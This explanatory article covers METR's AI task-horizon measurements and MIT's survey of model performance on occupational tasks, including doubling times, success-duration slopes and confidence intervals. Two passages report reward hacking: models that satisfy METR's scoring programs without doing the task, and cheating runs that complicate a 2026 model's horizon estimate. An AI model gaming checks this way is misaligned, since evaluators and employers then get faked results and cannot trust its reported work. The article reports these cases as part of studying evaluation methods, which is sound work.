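# The growth of AI task horizons and the pace at which near-perfect performance on professional work arrives

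## The question and the terms it is put in

AI models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do increasingly long tasks on their own. Researchers measure a task's length by the time a competent person would need to do it, and the length of task the best models can do has been doubling every few months. People disagree about what this means for those who do such work for a living. Much of the disagreement is about how long models take to go from failing at a given kind of professional task to almost always succeeding at it.

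An analyst might spend a full working day on a report about a company's competitors, collecting figures, reconciling the ones that conflict and writing up what they mean. Suppose the best model available today produces an acceptable version one time in five. A model released a year from now might succeed nineteen times in twenty, which would give the analyst and her employer about a year's notice. Or the success rate might rise slowly, by several percentage points a year, and nobody could leave the report to a model without checking its work until well into the 2030s.

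OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a real case involving tasks of roughly this length. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that the company's AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor) completed on their own rose from 13% to 35%. The rate nearly tripled in seven months, but the agents still failed about two times in three, so the results so far are consistent with either account.

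### Two bodies of evidence

METR is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, meaning the best-performing models available at a given date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its best-known method. The researchers paid skilled professionals to do timed tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gave AI models the same tasks. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Software scores each result, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains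 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The other main body of evidence comes from FutureTech, a research group at MIT, and is based on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks that involve producing text and used a model to turn each into short, concrete cases. They then collected answers to these cases from 41 models. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation, who were not told that AI had written the answers, rated how a manager would view them on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that the manager could use the answer without edits. The researchers call a 7 "minimally sufficient" and use it as their main threshold for whether a model could do the task.

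METR and the MIT survey have roughly complementary strengths. METR uses measured task times and mechanical scoring, but covers only a narrow band of computer work. The MIT survey covers the text-based parts of nearly the whole range of American occupations, but its task lengths are raters' estimates and its measure of success is based on opinion.

### Task duration, success rate and task horizon

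*Task duration* is the time a competent human needs to complete a task, and it measures the task's length whether a human or an AI does it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls this a common currency for very different kinds of work. However, task duration doesn't always match how hard a task is for AI. Some spatial or simple physics puzzles take a person moments but defeat the models, while AI quickly completes other jobs that would take a person an extremely long time.

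The competent professionals in METR's definition know their field but are new to the particular task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project. An analyst who has written the same report every quarter for six years is much faster at it than a new hire. A long task in METR's sense has steps that depend on one another, as when someone tracks down a fault in a complex system and each repair exposes the next problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

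*Success rate* is the share of attempts at a given kind of task whose results meet a stated standard. The rate has to be reported with the standard, because the same answers in the MIT survey have a much lower success rate if they must beat an average worker's than if they only need to be usable. An average can also hide differences between tasks. METR reports that on tasks close to the length GPT-5, a 2025 model, completed half the time, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and was erratic on the rest. For an employer, this is quite different from a 50% chance of success on every task, at least if the employer can tell in advance which group a task belongs to.

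A model's *task horizon* is the task duration at which researchers predict it will succeed at a stated rate. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours. Its 80% horizon will be shorter because models generally succeed more often on shorter tasks, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

A ten-hour horizon measures how long humans need for a task, not how long the model runs or can be left alone. METR reports that when agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would work in rounds. The analyst's day-long report is an eight-hour task even if the model finishes it in a morning.

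### Log-odds and the success-duration curve

Percentages are an awkward scale for progress near the top. A one-point gain from 50% to 51% barely matters, while a one-point gain from 99% to 100% removes every remaining failure. Statisticians therefore often use *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate.

| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Odds (successes per failure) | Log-odds |
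|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 200 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 999 | 6.91 |

On the log-odds scale, the step from 99% to 99.9% (2.31) is longer than the step from 50% to 80% (1.39), and each further nine adds a step of about the same length. "Near-perfect" is therefore too vague on its own.

The *success-duration curve* plots a model's success rate against task duration. Duration runs along the horizontal axis, where each equal step to the right makes the task ten times longer (six minutes, one hour, ten hours, a hundred hours). For a typical model, the curve starts high on the left, falls as tasks get longer, and levels off near zero if the durations extend far enough. The 50% horizon is the duration at which the curve crosses 50%.

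Redraw the same graph with log-odds up the side and the curve becomes a straight line, or at least both research teams assume that it does. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked the assumption on METR's data and found that it holds fairly well except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for the models. With the straight line granted, Mertens and colleagues write the chance of success *p* on a task of duration *T*, for a frontier model released at date *R*, as

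$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} T + \delta R$$

The constant α only sets the starting level. The rest of the dispute turns on the other two quantities.

The *slope*, β, is the change in log-odds of success when a task gets ten times longer, and it is negative when longer tasks are harder. As an illustration, a model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 35% of ten-hour tasks if the slope were −2, and on about 75% if it were −0.3.

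The *release-date trend*, δ, is the yearly gain in log-odds from newer frontier models. It raises the whole line without changing its slope. The MIT paper estimates δ directly, as part of the equation. METR fits a curve for each model separately and then plots the horizons against release dates, so its headline result is a *doubling time*, the time it takes for the horizon at a fixed success rate to double.

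The doubling time alone doesn't determine how fast the analyst's report goes from 20% to 95%. In the equation above, the horizon grows at a speed of δ divided by the size of β, so a short doubling time can come from models that improve a lot each year or from a curve that is nearly flat. If the horizon doubles every four months and the slope is −2, the log-odds on any given task rise by about 1.8 a year, and the report gets from 20% to 95% in roughly two and a half years. If the slope is −0.3, the same doubling time implies a rise of only about 0.27 a year, and the same improvement takes sixteen years, so two people who agree on every point of METR's chart can still differ by more than a decade on when the report reaches 95%.

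### Capability, reliability, adoption and employment

People arguing about AI and work often conflate four questions. *Capability* is whether a model can do a task at all. *Reliability* is how often it succeeds. *Adoption* is whether firms use it for that task, and *employment* is what then happens to jobs and wages.

A model that writes an acceptable analyst's report half the time is clearly capable of the task, but its usefulness depends on how the drafts are checked. An analyst who can spot a bad draft in twenty minutes may save hours a week. Without any check, about half the reports the firm sends to clients will be bad.

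Adoption adds obstacles that neither body of evidence measures. In the MIT survey, each model received everything it needed in the prompt. In an office, much of that information may be in someone's inbox or restricted to certain staff, and Mertens and colleagues stress that integrating it can be difficult, costly or subject to regulation. In an interview for Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against reading success rates as the share of tasks that firms "can or should" automate today. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, similarly argues that automation is not yet widespread because most valuable work doesn't come as well-defined, hour-long tasks, and somebody first has to figure out what needs doing and coordinate with everyone involved.

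Task horizons are even less direct evidence about employment, since the analyst also sits in meetings and talks to clients. Losing one task to AI could leave her with a better job, a worse one or none, depending partly on how much expertise the task took. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't estimate how many jobs AI can displace, although some chief executives have changed strategy because they think AI might eventually replace whole departments. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs.

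### The two positions

People who expect a fast transition reason that if the horizon keeps doubling every few months, tasks that take a person a day will soon fall well within it, followed by tasks that take a week or a month. If the success-duration curve is also steep, each kind of task spends little time in the range where models succeed only sometimes. Mertens and colleagues call this abrupt shift from failure to success on a narrow set of tasks a *crashing wave*. The most alarmed add that AI is now speeding up AI research, so past trends may understate future progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, expects a runaway version of this feedback in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which also describes many premises of such forecasts as hotly contested. These forecasts are mainly about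 AI research, and applying them to other professional work, such as an analyst's, requires further assumptions.

Those who expect a gradual transition, chiefly Mertens and colleagues, think the curve for ordinary text-based work is fairly flat, so models improve on short and long tasks together. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a *rising tide*. They project usable work on the large majority of such tasks by 2030 and near-perfect performance several years later, and they consider even this a fast scenario because it assumes that progress doesn't slow. They infer an *adjustment window* of several years in which workers, firms and governments can prepare before AI does most of this work reliably. "The key point is that this gives us time," Mertens told Murray. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that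 benchmark horizons greatly exceed what AI manages on real work inside the companies that build it.

Gradual improvement can still be fast. A flat curve means that tasks of all lengths improve together, but it doesn't limit how quickly they improve. In the equation, the time the analyst's report takes to go from 20% to 95% depends only on δ. If δ were 4 a year, the report would do so in about thirteen months however flat the curve was, and so would nearly all her other work.

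## How the task horizon is measured and how fast it has grown

METR infers a model's task horizon from timed human work, scored model runs and a fitted curve. Choices at each step change the estimate, some by a few percent and some by a factor of two.

### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR starts by assembling tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite it introduced in January 2026, has 228 of them in 79 families of similar tasks. In a note for METR, one of the main researchers behind the 2025 paper writes that task developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. The suite also needs very easy tasks, because the chart goes back to GPT-2 (2019), whose horizon was roughly a second. Without them the error bars would be extremely wide.

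METR then times people on the tasks. The professionals it hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, work with roughly the same instructions and tools as the models, and try to finish as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4) and the ordinary average is two and a half. Using ordinary averages would increase the measured task lengths by about 25%. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time, often because too few people succeeded, and according to Nguyen and Fithian it uses a time supplied by an expert instead.

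Next, METR runs the model. A language model on its own only produces text, so the staff wrap it in a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools and returns the results. They choose and adjust the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks. The model then gets six independent attempts at every task in the main suite, within limits on time and on how much text it may produce. METR says these runs, about a thousand in total, should take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and tasks need repair. The staff also spend some of that time looking for *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. METR flags suspicious runs with language models and keyword searches, and several people review them and change the scores where necessary.

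The results for each model go into a logistic regression, which finds the curve that best predicts success from task duration:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b \log_2 T$$

Here *p* and *T* mean the same as in the MIT equation, *a* is the model's general level, and *b* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles (METR counts in doublings rather than tenfold steps). METR gives less weight to tasks from large families, because a model tends to succeed or fail at similar tasks together. The 50% horizon is the duration at which the right-hand side equals 0, and the 80% horizon is where it equals 1.39.

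Finally, METR plots the 50% horizons against the models' release dates, on a vertical axis where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line through the models that were at the frontier when they were released. The line's slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to estimate any model's own horizon. The nearly straight line on METR's chart is therefore an empirical finding rather than an artifact of the curve-fitting.

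### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve relating the model's success rate to task length.

In minutes, the horizons are 289 and 27. The first is 10.7 times the second, which is 3.42 doublings. Over that distance the log-odds fall from 1.386 to 0, so each doubling of task duration costs the model

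$$b = \frac{1.386}{3.42} = 0.405$$

and the level is $a = 0.405 \times \log_2 289 = 3.31$. For a two-hour task, the equation then gives log-odds of 3.31 − 0.405 × 6.91 = 0.51, which is a success rate of about 63%. For an eight-hour task it gives −0.30, or about 43%. A task of the same length as the analyst's report, but taken from METR's suite, would therefore come out right a little less than half the time.

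Two numbers determine the whole fitted curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. According to METR's note on limitations, a model's 80% horizon can go *down* because it got better at very hard tasks. Successes on the longest tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter duration, even if the model does no worse on short tasks. Opus 4.5 may be a case of this. Its 50% horizon was the longest METR had then recorded, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. The Decoder concluded that the model mainly excels at longer tasks. This may be right, but the fitting method could produce the same pattern. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claims in the rest of its title that the 80% horizons are "an order of magnitude off".

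The growth rate comes from comparing models' horizons with their release dates. On Time Horizon 1.1, the newer task suite, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) has one of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings in 29 months, which gives a doubling time of 4.9 months. On the older suite, the same models have horizons of 5.4 and 138 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 6.2 months. METR fits its trend lines to all frontier models since 2023 and gets doubling times of 4.3 months on the new suite and 5.4 on the old. The two suites give different results for the same models mostly because the tasks changed. Some random variation between runs also contributed, and new testing software had a small effect.

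### The horizons so far

Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated that the task horizon doubled about every seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that keeps a curve from fitting noise in the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at recent rates, so the mistake had little effect on the trend. However, the January figures for the newest models, including the one for Opus 4.5 in the table below,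 are somewhat high.

By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate of its task horizon as 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. In May, METR estimated a horizon of about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its task suite. The figure is best read as a sign that the model had reached the limit of what the suite can measure.

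*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's update of 20 November, which adds much longer tasks under the name TH2 and estimates that the task horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

| Date | What METR published | Result (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First paper, 170 tasks | Doubling about every 7 months, 2019–2025; Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 min (28–94 min) |
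| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | Doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024; Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h (5–66 h) |
| March 2026 | Correction of the fit | Recent 50% horizons fall by up to 20%, earlier ones by less |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | About 16 h, at the limit of the suite |
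| November 2026 | Update with longer TH2 tasks | Doubling about every 3.6 months |

METR doesn't test every model. In mid-2026 its chart had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A missing model can make progress look briefly slower, or make the next model on the chart look like a bigger jump than it was.

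### One exponential, or a faster one since 2024?

People often describe the growth of task horizons as a steady exponential. How steady it looks depends on where the line starts.

| Models included in the trend | Older suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using older-suite horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
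| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

These doubling times imply large differences in annual growth. A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, one every 131 days by about 7, and one every 89 days by about 17.

On both suites, the doubling time is shorter when the trend starts in a later year, so the new tasks alone can't explain the apparent acceleration, though they do add to it. METR estimates that progress since 2023 is about 20% faster on the new suite, because the switch lowered the measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks these estimates changed because the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties. It considers the new suite better overall, but it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and a different reasonable selection might have given a doubling time some weeks longer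 or shorter.

The early evidence for a faster trend was thin. Kwa and colleagues mentioned in 2025 that progress might have sped up to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that only six data points supported this. Later evidence is more convincing because nobody could have chosen the starting date to suit it. According to METR's note on limitations, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months. Opus 4.6 then landed above the trend line. The November update's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two post-2023 figures from January.

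Forecasters who relied on the older trend guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a January 2026 forecast of the longest task horizon at the end of that year. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours. The median guess was raised to 24 hours, and the 80th percentile was about 40. A month later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of roughly 12 hours. Doubling every seven months from there would bring the horizon to about 32 hours by December, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 82.

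One remaining reason for doubt concerns the long tasks. The note on limitations includes a point from Tom Cunningham, also at METR, that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so if METR systematically misjudges how long they take, it could also be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart, and on Time Horizon 1.1 the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes between them, a doubling every 3.7 months. If inflated estimates had made Opus 4.5's horizon look twice as long as it really was, the true figure would be 160 minutes and the doubling time 6.4 months, which is close to the old trend. No one has shown that the estimates are off by that much, or in that direction. But over a period this short, a twofold error is enough to create or hide an acceleration, whereas over the six years since GPT-2 it would change the doubling time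 by less than 10%.

Growth has probably been faster since 2024, with the task horizon doubling every three to four and a half months. The data are much less informative about future growth. In 2025 METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* repeats the comparison with the Time Horizon 1.1 data and a more elaborate statistical model. Four growth curves fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

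There are arguments that growth will slow and arguments that it will speed up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a checkable result) took up a sizable share of AI companies' computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the rest. METR's November doubling time shows no slowdown yet. The argument for faster growth is that an AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The note on limitations calls this a good argument but adds that there is little data on when or how sharply the curve would bend. In one well-known forecasting model, changing only the assumption about this bend can move the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Mother Jones reports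 that METR also found work inside Anthropic now goes very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, which would favor faster growth if it holds up.

### How much a single horizon can tell

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Eight hours is well inside that interval, so it's unclear from METR's data whether the model completes eight-hour tasks more or less than half the time. Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

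METR gets these intervals by *bootstrapping*. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, fits the curve again, and repeats this many thousands of times. The interval contains 95% of the resulting horizons, so a wide interval means the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. For most models the upper and lower ends have been about a factor of two from the estimate, but for Opus 4.6 the upper end is more than five times the estimate.

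The confidence intervals for the best models are wide because METR has too few tasks that these models fail. To estimate where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little data to limit the upper end of its interval. Increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 lowered the upper end for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the horizon estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human times for only 5 of the 31, one fewer than in the old suite. The durations of the other 26 are estimates, even though these long tasks matter most for measuring the newest models.

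Running the model more often on the same tasks would hardly help. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent, as METR's basic method assumes, that would happen about 60% of the time. A model's sixth attempt at a task therefore adds little to the first five, and a thousand runs contain much less information than a thousand independent runs would.

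The bootstrap also leaves out some sources of error, such as the testing software. When METR moved to a new system in January, it ran five models on its old tasks in both systems. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in the old system and 78 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Most of these differences may be due to chance, but METR found that o3 and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, scored significantly better in the old system, probably because that system's scaffold suited them.

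Cheating is another source of uncertainty, and it can matter more. METR has three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, depending on how it scores the attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model honestly succeeds twice at a long task, honestly fails twice and cheats twice. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success and 50% if METR drops those attempts. Which to use is a judgment call. Counting cheating as failure seems natural, since an employer whose programmer faked the result would not have the program. But a model that found a loophole might have solved the task if the loophole hadn't been there, in which case 33% understates its ability. Because the suite has few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can move the 50% point a long way.

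Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview because he considers the 50% success level arbitrary. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he grants that the model had more or less exhausted METR's tasks at that level, but argues that the same tasks would still have left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right that the suite ran out first for the 50% horizon. But that doesn't mean METR could simply have switched to 80%, because its two-parameter curve estimates the 80% horizon partly from results on tasks of quite different lengths.

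METR gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite, but METR's note says it is unclear whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between two models are somewhat safer, because both did the same tasks and an unusual task tends to affect both alike. Even so, the note says there is little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

### Two reanalyses

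Outside researchers have reanalyzed METR's data using different statistical assumptions. Two reanalyses from autumn 2026 address the two parts of the measurement: how human time relates to difficulty for AI, and the human times themselves.

Nguyen and Fithian checked METR's straight line by replacing it with a flexible curve that can only rise or stay level and is shared by all 26 models in their data. To test the curve, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their predictions were more accurate than the straight line's on all twelve measures they used.

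Equal distances on METR's chart can represent unequal progress because of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The steps from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to 5 hours look the same size, since both are tenfold increases, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first is much easier for a model. A model that can do three-minute tasks already has most of the ability needed for thirty-minute tasks. The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their corrected estimates fall outside METR's own 95% intervals.

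Models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 and early 2025, but this undermines the steady trend less than one would expect. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score, which they can plot without converting it into minutes of human time. When they rescale these scores to fit METR's axis, the scores are almost identical to METR's horizons. The flat stretch had little effect on METR's straight line because the line also had to fit the tasks on either side. METR's chart therefore shows fairly well how ability grew, even where its labels in minutes are off. Recent models have horizons of several hours, where the relation is close to straight, so the correction changes little for them. For tasks of several days or weeks, no one yet knows whether the line stays straight, flattens again or gets steeper.

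The other reanalysis appeared on LessWrong on 29 November. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, starts from the fact that METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few people or from an estimate. The author carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons and doubling times. (An AI wrote nearly all of the code, and the analysis is a forum post without peer review, though the code is public.)

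Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less robust. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because a person giving up after three hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR knew about this effect but left failures out, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The biggest shift came from assuming that all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another. This moves every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before counting uncertainty about the tasks.

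Such errors don't change the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler identifies one that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the times recorded for those tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports. This bias would offset the error Cunningham worries about if the estimates for long tasks are too high, and add to it if they are too low. METR could check for the bias using records of who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested.

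The uncertainty about the level has a fairly small effect on forecasts of when models will reach a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by a little over four months at 3.6 months per doubling and a little over eight at seven months per doubling. The doubling time matters more the further ahead the target is. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings beyond the 12 hours of Opus 4.6. Models would reach that horizon in the spring of 2027 at the faster rate and in the spring of 2028 at the slower one. Kwa and colleagues had originally expected it around 2030.

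These dates apply to software and research tasks like METR's. In a follow-up study of other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. Horizons in mathematics were about the same as in software. On tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive images poorly. A field that far behind would trail software by 19 to 24 months if horizons in both doubled every 3.6 months, and by three to four years if they doubled every seven months.

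## How steeply success falls as tasks get longer

Longer tasks are harder for AI models in both METR's tests and the MIT survey, but the two differ on how much harder. The size of that effect determines whether models improve on one narrow range of tasks at a time or on nearly all tasks at once.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of −2, roughly the slope METR finds for a single model, succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. It rarely fails on much shorter tasks and rarely succeeds on much longer ones, so a slightly better model changes little at either end. Most of the improvement happens on tasks between 24 minutes and ten hours long, and this range moves toward longer tasks with each new model. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a crashing wave.

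With a slope of −0.27, the main estimate from the MIT survey, the task a model completes 20% of the time is about 20 billion times as long as the task it completes 80% of the time. That range is wide enough to include any paid job, so a better model raises the success rate on all of them by similar amounts. This pattern, a rising tide, is at one end of a continuum and the steeper pattern is at the other. Mertens and colleagues don't specify a slope that divides them.

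A crashing wave in the paper's sense is also sudden, which requires both a steep slope and a band that moves quickly. The band's speed depends on the release-date trend δ.

Mertens and colleagues offer one explanation of where the slope comes from. Suppose a task contains a chain of critical steps, each depending on the ones before, and the model fails if it makes a fatal mistake anywhere along the chain. Let the number of steps grow with task duration as $T^{\gamma}$, and let the number of steps the model survives vary at random, with a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale. The success rate then follows the logistic curve that both teams use, and the slope is

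$$\beta = -\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}$$

A task ten times longer has ten times as many dependent steps if γ is 1, but only 1.8 times as many if γ is 0.25. A flat curve would then mean that long office tasks contain more work than short ones but not much longer chains of dependent steps. For example, a longer report may have more sections, but one weak section doesn't ruin the rest.

However, the slope also depends on σ. If chance strongly affects models' results, or if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, the curve will be flat even when long tasks have long chains. The slope alone therefore can't show whether a flat curve comes from short chains or a large σ. Mertens and colleagues present the chain as one possible interpretation, and their estimates don't rely on it.

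### How the survey worked

The current version of Mertens and colleagues' paper, dated 21 July 2026, covers 6,648 O\*NET tasks. They started with 18,786 and had GPT-4 screen out those where a language model would save less than about 10% of the time needed, which left 11,768. They dropped another 232 because they couldn't produce enough usable test cases. The first wave of data collection, between September 2025 and July 2026, reached 6,648 of the remaining tasks.

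GPT-5 wrote the test cases, each a scenario of about 150 words. In a five-minute case, a waiter whose till has broken down must write three separate bills for a table of five, with a happy-hour discount, two tax rates and a gift card. In a four-hour case, the task is to prepare a project status presentation for a customer's steering committee. In a week-long case, it is to design a nine-month program to train future leaders at a manufacturing firm.

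Five of the 41 models answered each case, in at most 700 words. The models date from June 2023 to August 2025. In the restaurant bill case, one model put $6 on each of two bills for half a plate of calamari, although the whole plate cost $6 after the discount. The rater marked the answer down for factual errors. Another model put $3 on each bill and got a good rating.

The researchers recruited raters in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants. Each rater first confirmed that a case was realistic and typical of the task, then scored the five answers and estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers excluded raters who failed more than one of four attention checks, gave nearly the same score to everything, rushed, contradicted themselves or gave implausible time estimates. In total, they replaced about 43% of the data they first collected.

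The remaining data contain 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 cases. The median task takes a person 2.75 hours, and the middle 80% take between half an hour and 25 hours.

### What the survey found

Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient. About 50% were as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. When task duration grows tenfold, the log-odds of a minimally sufficient answer fall by 0.27. Near the average success rate, that is a drop of only 6.6 percentage points.

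For frontier models in the second quarter of 2024, the fitted success rate fell from 67% on tasks of about six minutes to 44% on tasks of about five days, a drop of 23 percentage points as tasks became about 1,200 times longer. Almost all the tasks in the survey fall between those two durations.

The slope stays small, ranging from −0.17 to −0.25, when the researchers control for rater, occupation and model. The flattest estimates come from comparing tasks within the same occupation, so part of the −0.27 slope reflects occupations whose tasks are both longer and harder than average.

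| Job family | Success rate | Average duration | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 h | −0.39 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 h | −0.34 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 h | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 h | −0.28 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 h | −0.18 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 h | −0.14 |
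| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 h | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 h | +0.07 (not significant) |

In half of the 22 job families, the slope is indistinguishable from zero. In law this may be because there are only 600 ratings, but healthcare practitioners have more than 5,000, so the curve there does seem almost flat. The standard errors rule out a slope as steep as −1 in any family.

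Newer models outperform older ones by about the same amount at every task length. According to the regression coefficients, models released in 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about 9 points on both one-hour and hundred-hour tasks. The advantage of bigger models shrinks as tasks get longer. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat smaller ones by about 10 points on six-minute tasks but only about 5 on hundred-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may take extra training in how to combine the parts, which size alone doesn't provide.

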